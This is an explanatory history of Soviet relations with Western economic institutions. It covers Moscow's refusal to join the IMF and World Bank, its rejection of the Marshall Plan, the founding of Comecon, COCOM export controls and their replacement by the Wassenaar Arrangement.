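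Soviet officials by then understood that the Fund would not finance reconstruction and that the Bank might lend on worse terms than Washington would. Minkova concludes that Moscow wanted to sign in exchange for credit, as the British had, and feared looking weak if it signed without any. She concedes that nobody has proved this. Her strongest evidence is a set of instructions that the trade ministry wrote in May 1946 for a delegation to economic talks. The delegation could announce that the Soviet Union was ready to join the Fund and the Bank if the United States granted the loan and settled Lend-Lease on acceptable terms. The instructions show that the government still treated membership as something to exchange for American concessions, though they do not establish what Stalin was thinking five months earlier.

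Worsening relations explain why joining became less attractive to Moscow. In the second half of 1945, the allies were quarrelling over Poland, Iran, Turkey and Korea, and the American atomic bomb had changed the balance between them. Pechatnov gives this explanation the most weight. The timing fits it poorly, however, because Molotov refused three days after a fairly successful meeting of foreign ministers in Moscow. The effects of distrust and the lack of a loan are also hard to separate, since bad relations were one reason the loan did not come.

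*Capitalism's Fellow Traveler* (Sanchez-Sibony, 2014) argues from Moscow archives that the Soviet Union wanted to trade with the capitalist world and was never self-sufficient by political choice. The loan request and the work of the commission fit this view better than the emphasis in *Stalin, the Politburo, and the Onset of the Cold War 1945-1946* (Resis) on the militant return of Marxist-Leninist ideology after the war. Still, Stalin could have wanted foreign machinery without wanting foreign officials to examine Soviet accounts.

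The documents best support the explanation that Moscow refused to join because a bargain failed. Moscow saw limited economic value in membership, partly because of its concerns about secrecy and voting weight. It hoped to get American credit in return for joining, and lost interest as the credit became less likely.

### Kennan's telegram and the trade talks

The refusal puzzled officials in Washington and was part of the background to the diplomat George Kennan's telegram, which shaped the American policy of containing Soviet power. The telegram, *The Charge in the Soviet Union (Kennan) to the Secretary of State* (Kennan, 1946), answered a State Department request for a general analysis of Soviet policy after a speech by Stalin on 9 February. The American Social History Project's *A U.S. Diplomat Writes a "Long Telegram"* gives the common account, that Kennan was answering an earlier question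 from the Treasury to the Moscow embassy about why the Soviet Union was not supporting the Bank and the Fund. Kennan's memoirs encouraged this simpler story.

The day before Kennan sent his Long Telegram, Secretary of State James Byrnes told the Soviets that Washington would discuss all economic questions between the two countries together. His list included the loan, Lend-Lease, navigation on international rivers, copyright and claims by American citizens. Moscow wanted to discuss the loan with only a few related matters. The two governments exchanged notes until June, often taking a month to reply, and never began full negotiations.

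Byrnes's list also covered American proposals for an International Trade Organization, which Harriman had delivered on 21 December 1945. Two Soviet officials, Amazasp Arutyunyan and Vladimir Gerashchenko, told Molotov that the proposals were largely unacceptable. They advised attending the preliminary talks anyway, to try to remove harmful clauses and learn what the others wanted, even if the Soviet Union never joined. Their advice was good for any state unsure about a new institution, but Moscow didn't follow it. Its ministries prepared detailed instructions in 1946, and its delegate supported the first UN resolution on a trade conference, but according to Jacobson, the Soviets then missed the conferences in London, Geneva and Havana.

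Twenty-three countries signed the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), a treaty to lower tariffs, at Geneva in October 1947. They and 30 others signed the trade organization's charter at Havana in March 1948, but the United States never ratified it and the organization was never created. GATT governed much of world trade until 1995. The Soviet Union was still outside GATT in November 1989, when SUNS (1989) reported that the United States, the European Community and other leading Western economies opposed letting it join or even observe.

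### Departures and late entry

Poland and Czechoslovakia belonged to the Fund while their communist governments depended on Moscow, so their conduct is a reasonable guide to how the Soviet Union might have behaved as a member. Poland left in March 1950, accusing the Fund of serving American policy, and returned in 1986. Czechoslovakia changed its exchange rate without consulting the Fund and then refused to supply the data needed to assess the new rate. Soviet officials had worried about the same duties on exchange rates and disclosure in 1944. The Fund ended Czechoslovakia's membership on 31 December 1954, the only time it had ever forced a country out. Czechoslovakia remained in GATT, which required less of it.

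When Czechoslovakia's communist government tried to rejoin the IMF in 1989, Fund officials expected the United States and other creditors to oppose its return. They used the need to study the Czech economy as a reason for delay. Czechoslovakia rejoined in September 1990, after a revolution and free elections.

By 1989, Soviet officials were also preparing to join, according to a government paper in the University of Maryland's digital archive. In December 1990 the White House (1990) proposed a "special association", which would give Moscow expert advice before anyone considered full membership. Crossen and Momani found in *Rebuking Soviet IMF Membership in an Era of Glasnost* that the leading Western economies rejected Mikhail Gorbachev's application because they doubted his commitment to a market economy. The IMF offered technical assistance and monitoring of reforms under its *Special Association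 Agreement with the Soviet Union* (1991), signed that October. The Soviet Union dissolved two months later.

Russia joined the Fund on 1 June 1992 with about 3 percent of total quotas, compared with the 13.6 percent reserved for the Soviet Union in 1944. Russia was smaller and much weaker than the Soviet Union had been, and the Fund had many more members, so joining late explains at most part of the drop. But Moscow was in a weaker position to bargain over the rules and its share in 1992, when it needed the Fund's money, than in 1944, when the Americans wanted it to sign.

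### Working without Moscow

The Fund and the Bank continued their work without the Soviet Union. The exchange-rate system lasted until the United States abandoned it in 1971, and TLS describes the period as one of low inflation and steady growth. Moscow's absence does not explain this success. In the late 1940s the Marshall Plan gave Western Europe far more money than the Fund did, and most of the region's currencies did not become freely convertible until the end of 1958.

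The Soviet Union's absence made it easier for the Fund to insist on data and consultation, since it did not have to excuse a great power, and to expel Czechoslovakia, since there was no Soviet director on its board. But the Fund did not become nearly universal until the 1990s, and it could not serve as a regular meeting place for American and Soviet finance officials. Staying out of the Fund also did not fully separate the Soviet Union from the Bretton Woods economy. Sanchez-Sibony (2023), in *Introduction*, describes the country as an enthusiastic participant in the later Bretton Woods economy, drawn in by its energy and financial dealings.

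With 12 percent of the vote, the Soviet Union could have blocked very little in the Fund, so its membership would probably not have caused the paralysis that vetoes caused in the Security Council. The greater danger was that it would stay in, withhold its economic data and change its exchange rate as it pleased. Expelling Czechoslovakia did the Fund little harm, but expelling the Soviet Union would have been much harder because it would have held the third-largest quota.

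## Why did Moscow reject the Marshall Plan and found Comecon?

In June 1947, the Marshall Plan seemed to offer Moscow the American credit it had failed to get in 1945. The Soviet government took the plan seriously enough to send Molotov to Paris with a delegation of more than a hundred. He left within a week, and Moscow then made its allies stay away too. In January 1949, it set up a parallel institution, the Council for Mutual Economic Assistance (Comecon).

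### The offer and its conditions

By the spring of 1947 Western Europe's recovery was faltering. Before the war it had relied on German coal and industry, but Germany was now divided into four occupation zones with no common economic policy. The American, British, French and Soviet foreign ministers met in Moscow in March and April but could not agree on Germany's future, largely because the Soviet Union wanted reparations from current German production and the Western powers refused. Stalin told Marshall to be patient, and Marshall concluded that Stalin was waiting for Western Europe to collapse. *New Evidence on the Soviet Rejection of the Marshall Plan, 1947* (Parrish and Narinsky, 1994) contains two studies based on Russian archives, in one of which Parrish suggests that Stalin may simply have been holding out for a better deal on Germany.

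Marshall's speech at Harvard on 5 June named no sum and excluded no country. In the text reproduced by NATO, he asked the Europeans to take the initiative and draw up a joint programme agreed by "a number, if not all" of them, which left room to go ahead without Moscow. Over the following weeks, it became clearer that governments would have to submit one coordinated plan, which meant showing each other their resources as well as their needs, and that German industry would contribute to the recovery. Congress was unwilling to approve more aid country by country, so the demand for a joint plan had a purpose apart from its effect on Moscow.

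The choice of forum also mattered. The Soviet Union wanted the planning done in the UN's Economic Commission for Europe, founded that March, where it already had a seat. American and British officials preferred a separate organization. LSE's *Telegram from the correspondent of TASU in London* (1947), a translated report from the Soviet news agency, attributes their preference to Germany not belonging to the UN.

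### What Moscow hoped to get

Soviet officials were suspicious of Marshall's speech but saw a possible opportunity in it. On 9 June the ambassador in Washington, Nikolai Novikov, cabled that he could see the outlines of a Western European bloc directed against the Soviet Union. The economist Evgenii Varga gave Molotov a more hopeful analysis later that month. He expected a slump in the United States and thought the country had to sell goods abroad on credit, even to countries that could never repay. He expected Washington to seek political benefits from the loans, but his reasoning implied that Moscow could bargain over them. Even Novikov recommended going to Paris to learn the terms and obstruct the formation of a bloc.

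The Politburo approved Soviet attendance on 21 June. The man who dealt with Bidault over the reply used the name Avalov. According to LSE's *Note handed by Comrade Avalov to Mr Bidault, 22 June 1947* (1947), he was Ivan Agayants, a Soviet intelligence officer who had obtained secret documents on the plan by the time Molotov's delegation arrived.

Moscow also wanted its allies to take part. On 22 June 1947, Molotov told his ambassadors to encourage the Polish, Czechoslovak and Yugoslav leaders to ask for a role (*Telegram from V.M. Molotov to Soviet embassies in Warsaw, Prague and Belgrade*). He planned to support countries that had suffered German occupation and to oppose a role for neutrals and Germany's former satellites.

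The draft negotiating brief, LSE's *Instructions to the Soviet Delegation at the Meeting of Foreign Secretaries* (1947), began with questions about how much aid there would be, whether it would come as Lend-Lease, dollars or credit for goods, and whether Americans would control how countries spent it. The delegation was to object to foreign inspectors, to conditions that infringed sovereignty, and to any plan that held back Eastern Europe's industrial development. It was also to keep out the International Monetary Fund and the World Bank, which Moscow had declined to join in 1945, and to insist that the four occupying powers settle German reparations before anyone used Germany's resources for a European plan.

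Vladimir Yerofeyev, a former member of Molotov's staff, told Narinsky in 1992 that Molotov wanted something like Lend-Lease, with no conditions imposed on Moscow. Molotov's brief left little room for the joint planning that Washington required.

### Six days in Paris

Bevin, Bidault and Molotov opened their talks on 27 June. No American took part, so Molotov spent much of the first session trying to get the others to find out what Washington was offering. A French diplomat found him "unusually mild".

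The disagreement was clear by the second meeting. The French and British wanted committees to examine each country's resources and needs and fit them into one programme. Molotov wanted each government to state its own needs, and the conference to add up the requests and send them to Washington. He reported on 29 June that the two approaches differed fundamentally, because the French plan covered European countries' domestic economies and their trade with each other.

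Early on Monday 30 June, Molotov received a cable from Moscow about talks in London between British ministers and Will Clayton, the American under secretary for economic affairs. According to the cable, the two sides had agreed to keep the plan outside the UN, treat Germany as the key to recovery and oppose Soviet reparations from current production. Narinsky credits Soviet intelligence with this information. Yet the news agency's correspondent had sent Moscow almost the same points two days earlier, after hearing them from an Associated Press reporter who intended to publish them. The cable probably confirmed Molotov's suspicions, but he had identified the main disagreement before it arrived.

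At that day's session Molotov insisted that the conference should not draft an all-round European programme and that only the four occupying powers could discuss Germany. That night he told Stalin that he did not expect any joint decision. Bidault proposed a last compromise on 1 July, but it failed.

Molotov gave his final refusal on 2 July, according to *Statement by Molotov (Paris, 2 July 1947)*, and warned that the Anglo-French plan would split Europe into two groups of states. Bevin and Bidault condemned the Soviet position at the fifth and last session, according to the press report *Talks in Paris on the Future of Europe Fail* (Papers Past). They then invited 22 other governments to a conference in Paris on 12 July.

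### Attend, wait, refuse

Moscow's first plan was to disrupt the new conference through its allies. On 5 July it told communist leaders in Eastern Europe and Finland that their countries should attend, denounce the plan and walk out with as many other delegations as possible. Yugoslavia had already decided to stay away, and Moscow asked Tito to reconsider. On 4 July Caffery had already reported Bidault's fear that some Soviet satellites would accept mainly to make difficulties (*The Ambassador in France (Caffery) to the Secretary of State*).

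Moscow began to retreat on the night of 6 July, when it advised the same leaders not to answer the invitation before 10 July. On the night of 7 July it told them to refuse. In that message it accused Britain and France of planning a Western bloc that would include western Germany, and it let each government choose its own excuse. According to MHHV's notice of Benn Steil's history of the Marshall Plan, Steil dates the start of the Cold War to this second message.

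The most likely reason for the reversal is that Moscow doubted it could control its own side at the conference. Poland and Czechoslovakia had shown real interest in American money. Communists led Czechoslovakia's coalition government but did not control its foreign ministry, and the Soviet ambassador in Paris warned that the country's intended delegate favoured the West.

Czechoslovakia had formally accepted the invitation on 7 July. When a Soviet diplomat brought the new instruction to reverse that decision the next day, Prime Minister Klement Gottwald, himself a communist, replied that his government would not support doing so. Stalin summoned a delegation to Moscow. On 9 July he met Gottwald alone while the other ministers waited, thinking Gottwald was asleep. Gottwald later told them he had reached an agreement with Stalin.

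The whole delegation met Stalin late that night. The Czechoslovak minutes, which Kaplan and Mastný introduced and analysed for the journal *Bohemia*, record him arguing that the credits were uncertain and that the great powers were using them as a pretext to isolate the Soviet Union. He said that Czechoslovak attendance would be a success for the West and called the matter "a question of friendship". Within two days, the government in Prague unanimously withdrew its acceptance. Foreign Minister Jan Masaryk reportedly told friends that he had gone to Moscow as the minister of a sovereign state and come back as a Soviet lackey. Poland also changed course abruptly, on 9 July.

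### Was the offer meant to be refused?

Before they invited the Soviet Union, the British and French already hoped it would refuse. On 18 June Caffery (1947), in *The Ambassador in France (Caffery) to the Secretary of State*, reported the British view that Russian participation would complicate matters and that it might be best if Moscow declined. Bevin and Bidault separately told him the same. The next day Caffery reported that the British had "a firm verbal commitment" from the French to continue without the Soviets. The two governments had to invite Moscow because openly excluding it could have caused a political crisis in France and Italy, where communists had just lost their places in government.

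The Americans were also prepared to go ahead without Moscow. In London, Clayton agreed that the programme could begin with a core of Western European countries and stay open to others. American officials had already decided that Eastern European countries could take part only if they loosened their almost exclusive economic ties to the Soviet Union. Bevin thought Moscow could not hold its satellites "against the attraction of fundamental help". Stalin therefore had good reason to fear that the plan threatened his control of Eastern Europe.

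Still, these documents do not show that the West would have turned Moscow away if it had accepted the terms. Withdrawing the invitation would have caused the crisis that Bevin and Bidault wanted to avoid, and Bidault looked for a compromise. He later said that Molotov could have lost nothing by staying and had chosen "the only way to lose for sure". Narinsky also calls the walkout a serious diplomatic blunder. Moscow could have delayed the programme from inside, and Congress might have refused to pay for a plan that included the Soviet Union.

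In *Tragedy of American diplomacy*, Michael Cox and Caroline Kennedy-Pipe blame the West in part for the division of Europe. According to *The Marshall Plan as Tragedy*, a critical reply by the historian Marc Trachtenberg, they argue that the United States refused to recognize Soviet security needs in Eastern Europe and played an important part in dividing the continent. They think a more flexible Western approach in Paris might have prevented this. Critics object that Cox and Kennedy-Pipe ignore the German question and offer no new evidence from Soviet archives.

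The objection about Germany is persuasive. The West needed German production for recovery, but Moscow would not release it until reparations were settled, and the four powers had just failed to settle them. Concessions on committees or inspectors would not have resolved that dispute. Moscow also rejected joint planning, and Clayton would not accept even the term "Lend-Lease" for the aid. Agreement required one side to give up something it considered essential.

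The offer was probably genuine only in the sense that Moscow could have accepted it. The Americans hoped it would not, and did little to make acceptance easier. Moscow had months of talks with them before Bretton Woods, but in 1947 it received its invitation only eight days before the Paris meeting, and the United States, which would provide the money, did not attend.

### Comecon on paper and in practice

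Moscow first responded to the Marshall Plan politically, by bringing nine European communist parties together in the Cominform in September 1947. The Cominform was meant to tighten Soviet control in the East and organize resistance to the plan in the West. Parrish argues that Stalin was acting defensively and had hoped until that summer for a limited settlement with the West. The Soviet Union also signed new bilateral trade agreements with its allies, which Western observers called the Molotov Plan.

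In Moscow in January 1949, the Soviet Union, Bulgaria, Czechoslovakia, Hungary, Poland and Romania agreed to create Comecon. In their communiqué, they blamed the United States, Britain and other Western countries for boycotting trade with states that had rejected the Marshall Plan. The United States had begun to require licences for exports to the Soviet bloc by late 1948, as Wallerstein and Snyder note in *The Evolution of U.S. Export Control Policy*. Yugoslavia's break with Stalin in June 1948 had given him another reason to bind the remaining allies together. Albania joined Comecon within weeks of its creation, and East Germany joined in 1950.

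Comecon did very little at first. Its council did not meet between November 1950 and March 1954. Moscow did not need a stronger organization while Stalin lived, since it could instruct each government directly. Comecon had no charter until 1959. Under the charter, each member had one vote, and recommendations required the consent of every member that declared an interest in the matter.

In 1962 Khrushchev proposed a common planning body to give Comecon more power. Romania refused, fearing that specialization would leave it supplying food and raw materials to richer members, and in 1964 it publicly defended each state's right to plan its own economy. Khrushchev dropped the proposal. Romania's objections were much the same as those Soviet negotiators had made to the Marshall Plan.

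Most Comecon trade remained bilateral. Each pair of governments negotiated lists of goods and tried to balance the value of what each side sold. If Poland sold more to Hungary than it bought, it could not normally use the surplus to buy Czechoslovak machinery. The "transferable ruble", introduced in 1964 as a unit for settling accounts, did not solve the problem, because a country with a surplus still needed its partner to agree to supply more goods.

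Comecon's Western counterpart was the Organisation for European Economic Co-operation (OEEC). Of the 22 governments invited to Paris, eight had refused and fourteen had joined Britain and France. *What's the context?* (2017), by the British Foreign Office's historians, puts American aid between 1948 and 1950 at $12 billion, of which Britain received $2.7 billion. The OEEC recommended how to divide the aid, but Washington made the final decision.

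| | OEEC | Comecon |
|---|---|---|
| Founding | April 1948, by 16 governments and the authorities of western Germany | January 1949, by the Soviet Union and five allies |
| Decisions | Agreement of all members, except those that declare no interest | Consent of every interested member |
| Settling trade | From 1950, each member's balance with all the others combined | Mostly separate balances between pairs of members |
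| Leading power | The United States paid but was not a full member | The Soviet Union was a member and the main supplier of fuel |
| Outcome | Became the OECD in 1961 | Dissolved in 1991 |

Unanimity therefore does not explain why the OEEC achieved more than Comecon. The OEEC's members had economies in which prices and private trade mattered, and American money helped finance a payments system that freed them from having to balance trade with each partner separately. Comecon's members could not easily free themselves in the same way while their governments fixed prices and none of their currencies was convertible.

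Comecon nevertheless lasted 42 years and later admitted Mongolia, Cuba and Vietnam. Its members depended heavily on Soviet oil and gas, and in the 1970s often paid less than the world price for oil. After communist governments fell across Eastern Europe in 1989 and Moscow stopped enforcing the bloc, the remaining members had little reason to keep its institutions. They began trading in convertible currency at world prices in January 1991 and signed an agreement in Budapest that June to dissolve Comecon. The Czech Republic joined the OECD in 1995, and Hungary and Poland followed in 1996. Russia opened membership talks in 2007, but the OECD suspended them in 2014 and ended them in 2022 after the invasion of Ukraine.

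## How did the Western export-control committee COCOM work, and what replaced it?

COCOM, the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, was a permanent committee in Paris through which Western governments limited what communist states could buy from the West. It was in place a year after January 1949, when the Soviet Union and its allies announced Comecon and complained of a Western trade boycott. COCOM outlasted the Soviet Union by two years, and Russia then became a founding member of the arrangement that replaced it.

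### A committee without a treaty

The United States began asking its West European allies to coordinate their export controls in 1948. It agreed on the general direction with Britain and France, then negotiated secretly with other governments, some of which doubted that an embargo was legal or feared for their neutrality. The governments settled the framework in November 1949. The founders probably never wrote their agreement down, according to *Multilateral Export Control Policy* (1979), by the US Congress's Office of Technology Assessment. Members agreed to follow the licensing rules that the group adopted unanimously.

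COCOM started work on 1 January 1950 with seven members: the United States, Britain, France, Italy, the Netherlands, Belgium and Luxembourg. Norway, Denmark, Canada and West Germany joined within months, Portugal in 1952, and Japan, Greece and Turkey in 1953. Sweden and Switzerland, which both made some of the goods on COCOM's lists, stayed out to protect their neutrality. They still cooperated informally and avoided sales that might cause a serious confrontation with COCOM members.

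A treaty would have required debates in national parliaments, including those of France and Italy, which had large communist parties. Even in 1979, West German officials thought that COCOM would probably collapse if governments had to ratify it. Because COCOM was informal, it could not punish a member that broke its rules. A group of ministers was supposed to set policy but soon stopped meeting, and mid-level diplomats and technical experts ran the committee.

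### What the lists covered

COCOM kept three lists. One covered munitions and another covered atomic energy, and members seldom argued about either. Most disputes concerned the third, the industrial list, which contained "dual-use" items such as computers and jet engines that have both civilian and military uses. It had three parts:

- List I: items that members agreed not to sell to communist states without COCOM's permission.
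- List II: items that they could sell up to a fixed quantity.
- List III: items that they could sell if they monitored how the buyer used them and reported the sale.

COCOM never published its lists. The political scientists Richard Cupitt and John McIntyre estimated their length from published national lists and private interviews.

| Date | Embargoed items | Circumstances |
|---|---|---|
| November 1949 | 86 | Founding |
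| January 1952 | 285 | Korean War |
| March 1954 | 265 | Eight months after the armistice |
| August 1954 | 170 | First general review |
| July 1958 | 118 | Second general review |
| August 1965 | 161 | After the 1964 review |
| March 1976 | 149 | Détente |

The number of items is a rough measure, because one entry may cover a single machine or a whole class, but the large changes are still informative. The list more than tripled in just over two years as the Cold War spread to Korea. Members then cut it by more than half between 1952 and 1958, when tensions had eased and West European governments wanted more trade. Later reviews mostly updated technical descriptions. Hostility between the blocs, which stalled much of the Security Council's work, gave COCOM's members a reason to cooperate.

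### One request, step by step

A government that wanted to sell something on List I had to ask COCOM for an exception. If a French company wanted to sell a listed computer to a Soviet ministry in 1977, for example, the French government would have had to ask COCOM first.

1. The company applies to the French government for a licence. If it obtained the computer from the United States under licence, it also needs the US Commerce Department's permission to re-export it.
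2. France submits the request to COCOM, whose delegates meet weekly in Paris. Each government then reviews it.
3. In Washington, the State Department takes the request to a working group that includes the Defense, Commerce, Energy and Treasury departments, with advice from the CIA. The officials consider what the computer can do, who will use it and for what, and whether Moscow could buy an equivalent elsewhere. If they disagree, more senior officials take over.
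4. COCOM is supposed to decide within 18 days. If it doesn't, the deadline moves by two weeks, after which France can grant further extensions a week at a time.
5. Every member must agree, so one objection is enough to defeat the request.
6. If COCOM approves, France can issue the licence. The Soviet buyer signs a statement promising to use the computer only for the stated purpose, though Western officials have little means of checking.
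7. If COCOM refuses, France can still declare that its national interest requires the sale. Members did this only about a dozen times in COCOM's first thirty years.

COCOM approved exceptions worth $11 million in 1967 and $214 million in 1977, roughly an elevenfold increase after adjusting for inflation. Computers made up half or more of the approved value from 1973 onward. The United States, the strictest member, submitted about half of all requests, because its companies were the preferred or only suppliers of many computers.

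COCOM rarely refused requests. In 1977 it rejected 31 of the 1,087 it considered, and the United States objected to 30 of those 31. But the procedure prevented more exports than the number of refusals suggests, because governments also withdrew requests. In 1976 they withdrew requests worth $187 million, more than the $162 million that COCOM approved. Officials also took some awkward cases directly to other governments, as Britain did when it first proposed selling Harrier jets to China.

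Delay was a more common complaint than refusal, and the United States caused most of the delays. The General Accounting Office, which audits the US government, examined 76 requests from 1977 and found that the American review could not normally meet COCOM's deadline, which some American officials did not know existed.

### American aid and the stricter rules for China

The United States had great influence over its allies in COCOM's early years because it was paying for much of their recovery. In 1949 American aid to Western Europe was almost $6.3 billion, more than three times the region's trade with Eastern Europe. By 1955 aid had fallen to $2.0 billion, and that trade had reached $2.5 billion.

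In 1951 Congress passed the Battle Act, which threatened to end aid to countries that exported restricted goods to the communist bloc. The president could continue the aid if stopping it would harm American security, and no president ever cut off a country's aid under the act. If the United States agreed to a COCOM exception for an ally's forbidden sale, the president had grounds for continuing aid. The Office of Technology Assessment could not determine whether the threat had deterred allies or whether Washington had preferred to avoid a confrontation. The State Department also published details of allies' sales each year, which may have discouraged some sales.

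Aid cannot explain why COCOM survived after the 1950s. By then, some allies had their own uses for it. West German officials believed it kept Japan vigilant about exports to Eastern Europe, which was far from Japan and did not threaten it. Japan could use the list as an excuse to refuse when China or the Soviet Union asked to buy sensitive ships or aircraft. Companies also had a commercial motive to watch for foreign competitors evading the controls.

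For several years, COCOM's members restricted trade with China more tightly than trade with the Soviet Union. During the Korean War, they set up a China Committee to control trade with China and North Korea. The stricter rules for China, known as the "China differential", became hard to defend after the armistice because China could get some of the banned goods through the Soviet Union. Britain announced in May 1957 that it would apply the same controls to both countries, and other allies followed. The United States kept its own near-total embargo on China until the early 1970s.

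By 1979, some allied governments instead wanted to treat China more generously than the Soviet Union. West German officials feared that this preference could break up COCOM, but the committee continued after members relaxed the rules for China in the 1980s.

### Strategic embargo or economic warfare?

COCOM's members broadly agreed on a strategic embargo, which withholds goods that would directly strengthen an opponent's armed forces. But they often suspected Washington of wanting economic warfare, which tries to weaken the opponent's whole economy and so can target almost any useful import. The United States restricted exports of more goods than COCOM did. In 1962 Congress amended US export law to cover goods that could add to an opponent's "military or economic potential", as Wallerstein and Snyder note.

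The distinction mattered that November, when the United States tried to stop its allies from selling large steel pipe for the Friendship pipeline, which would carry Soviet oil to civilians and Soviet troops in Eastern Europe. Washington took the proposal to NATO because it expected Britain to block it in COCOM. West Germany made its companies cancel contracts they had already signed. Britain ignored the NATO decision, and Italy and Japan also sold pipe. The pipeline opened about a year late, and the Soviet Union expanded its own pipe production.

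Many Europeans suspected that the pipe embargo was really meant to protect American oil companies from cheap Soviet oil. Similar suspicions arose in 1975, when the United States and Britain objected in COCOM to a West German nuclear power plant planned for Kaliningrad. They said they were concerned that the Soviet Union did not accept international inspections, but the American company Westinghouse was reportedly interested in the contract. West Germany abandoned the project in 1976, officially because the two sides could not agree on supplying electricity to West Berlin. The evidence for a commercial motive was weak in both cases, and blocking the plant would have hurt Westinghouse's chances of selling reactors to Moscow. But Washington defined military significance so broadly that such suspicions were easy to believe.

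### How much did the controls hurt the Soviet Union?

The case for the controls rests on NATO's military strategy. The alliance decided in the early 1950s that it could not match Soviet troop numbers and would rely on better weapons. If the Soviet Union could buy the same technology, that advantage would shrink. Delaying Soviet access by even a few years could be valuable, as long as Western technology kept advancing.

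Computers are probably the best example of such a delay. American companies dominated the market, so Moscow had few other places to buy the most advanced machines. In the late 1960s the Soviet Union and its Comecon partners began a joint programme to copy IBM's System/360, announced in 1964. Their first models appeared in the early 1970s, when IBM was already selling the next generation. COCOM was only one cause of the gap. Soviet industry also had trouble producing reliable components and bringing new technology into use, and a lack of money would have limited Western imports even without an embargo.

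The joint computer programme also supports the argument that controls pushed the bloc's members closer together. A Polish or Hungarian factory that could not buy a Western machine had more reason to rely on Soviet and East German suppliers. But COCOM probably only strengthened an existing dependence, because Moscow had tied these countries to its economy before COCOM existed, most visibly when it made Poland and Czechoslovakia refuse Marshall aid.

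The Soviet Union obtained some of the restricted technology through espionage. A Soviet intelligence officer whom the French code-named "Farewell" gave France documents listing the Western technology that Moscow wanted between 1979 and 1981, with a budget in rubles for each target. The documents showed that a lot of technology had leaked, but also that Moscow had to spend money and effort to get items it could not order openly. American officials used this evidence to argue for tighter controls, so their descriptions of the damage were also part of a political campaign.

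Legal trade could help the Soviet forces too. When they invaded Afghanistan in December 1979, they used trucks from the Kama River factory, which Western companies had built. COCOM's members then agreed not to propose any further exceptions for the Soviet Union while the occupation lasted. President Jimmy Carter also restricted American grain sales, which was much closer to economic warfare. His successor, Ronald Reagan, soon lifted the restrictions under political pressure.

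The controls also cost Western companies sales. In 1978 Carter refused to let the American company Sperry-Univac sell a computer to TASS, the Soviet news agency. He reversed the decision nine months later, but a French company won the contract.

Nobody has a reliable estimate of how much stronger the Soviet Union would have been without COCOM. The controls probably worked best where a few Western companies held a large technological lead, and worst for products such as steel pipe, which Moscow could buy from another country or learn to make.

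### The Toshiba-Kongsberg case

The most famous violation showed that a company could bypass COCOM's unanimity rule by deceiving its own government. Between 1982 and 1984, Toshiba Machine, a subsidiary of the Japanese electronics company Toshiba, delivered large milling machines to a shipyard in Leningrad. Kongsberg Våpenfabrikk, a Norwegian state-owned arms manufacturer, supplied the computer controls. The machines could shape ship propellers very precisely, and COCOM's rules prohibited their sale. Toshiba Machine obtained a Japanese licence by describing the machines as a simpler model, so COCOM never considered the sale.

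In December 1985 a former employee of the Japanese trading company that had arranged the deal wrote to COCOM. Japanese officials questioned Toshiba Machine and accepted its denial. The case became public in 1987, after American and Norwegian officials gathered more evidence. American officials said the machines had helped the Soviet Union build quieter submarines, which were harder to track. Members of Congress smashed a Toshiba radio with sledgehammers outside the Capitol, and Toshiba's chairman and president resigned.

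A 1988 US law banned imports from Toshiba Machine and Kongsberg's trading company for three years and stopped most federal purchases from Toshiba itself. COCOM had no power to impose these penalties. Japan and Norway strengthened their export controls.

The military damage is less certain than the violation. Soviet submarines were already getting quieter before the machines arrived. The Walker spy ring, which sold US Navy secrets to Moscow until 1985, had probably alerted the Soviets to how easily the Americans could hear their submarines. Norwegian police found that companies in several other COCOM countries had sold Moscow similar equipment. Better propellers may have helped, but their effect is hard to separate from that of Soviet engineering and other imports.

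### How COCOM became the Wassenaar Arrangement

The end of the Cold War removed COCOM's purpose. On 16 November 1993 its members, by then seventeen, agreed to close it and create a broader arrangement. This became the Wassenaar Arrangement, named after the Dutch town where governments negotiated it. COCOM ceased to exist on 31 March 1994, according to the Wassenaar Arrangement's official history, but members kept using its lists until the new arrangement was in place. COCOM's atomic energy list passed to the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which already included Moscow, according to NTI's *Wassenaar Arrangement*.

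Six states that had cooperated with COCOM without being members, among them Austria, Sweden and New Zealand, joined the talks in 1994. Russia, Poland, Hungary, the Czech Republic and Slovakia joined in September 1995. The United States had delayed Russia's entry until Russia promised to make no new arms deals with Iran. In December 1995 the governments agreed to establish the Wassenaar Arrangement, and by July 1996 it had 33 founding members. Russia was a founding member, but it had joined the negotiations more than a year after the former COCOM members began working on the rules and lists.

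| | COCOM | Wassenaar Arrangement |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Restrict exports to communist states | Prevent destabilizing build-ups of arms in any region |
| Moscow's position | Target | Founding member |
| Legal force | None | None |
| Changes to the lists | Unanimity | Consensus |
| Individual exports | One member could block an exception | Each government decides for itself |

Wassenaar's rules allow a government to approve a sale that another member has refused. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation contrasts this with COCOM, which had a rule against undercutting other members. Each exception to COCOM's controls required unanimous approval, but members could legally ignore its decisions. The Center's description of COCOM as having no veto over exports is correct only in this legal sense.

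Russia's membership therefore gave it a veto over which machines appeared on the common lists, but no say over whether, for example, Germany could sell a machine to India. China, a major arms exporter, never joined.

### Russia's veto over the lists since 2022

Russia's ability to block changes became a more serious problem after it invaded Ukraine in February 2022. In January 2024 the European Commission's *White Paper on Export Controls* (2024) cited reports that Russia had blocked important controls on emerging technologies. In its *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) of 8.9.2025* (2025), the Commission itself attributed the small number of changes to international control lists in 2024 to Russia's behaviour. Wassenaar's discussions are confidential, so it is difficult to tell how many proposals Russia has blocked and why.

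The Wassenaar Arrangement has continued to meet, and its members have still agreed on some changes. The plenary in late 2022 was the first since 2019 because of the pandemic, according to the arrangement's *Statement Issued by the Plenary Chair on 2022 Outcomes* (2022). The European Union's control list has since incorporated Wassenaar decisions from 2023, 2024 and 2025. Russia is not the only cause of delay. Adding a technology can take up to three years, because all 42 current members must agree and the plenary meets only once a year, according to *Rethinking the Wassenaar Minus One Strategy*, by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a think tank in Washington.

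Wassenaar has no procedure for expelling a member, and creating one would need Russia's consent. Russia can also block new members. Its objections have prevented Montenegro from joining, according to The Geopost's *Russia prevents Montenegro from joining international agreement on arms export control*.

### Coordinating without Russia

Like-minded governments have responded by adopting similar controls outside the arrangement, an approach often called "Wassenaar minus one". In 2024 France, Britain, Canada, Italy, Japan and others introduced or expanded national controls on technologies such as quantum computers and equipment for making semiconductors. That September, the United States added controls on 24 technologies, with a licence exception for countries that had equivalent rules. Nine European countries, Japan and Australia initially qualified for the exception for at least some of the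 technologies.

The approach needs no new treaty, but it can leave gaps. Goods move freely within the European Union, so a company might ship a product from a member state that controls it to one that does not, and export it from there. EU law allows a member state to apply controls from another member's national list, but does not require it to. The Commission could add items to the common EU list only if they reflected international commitments.

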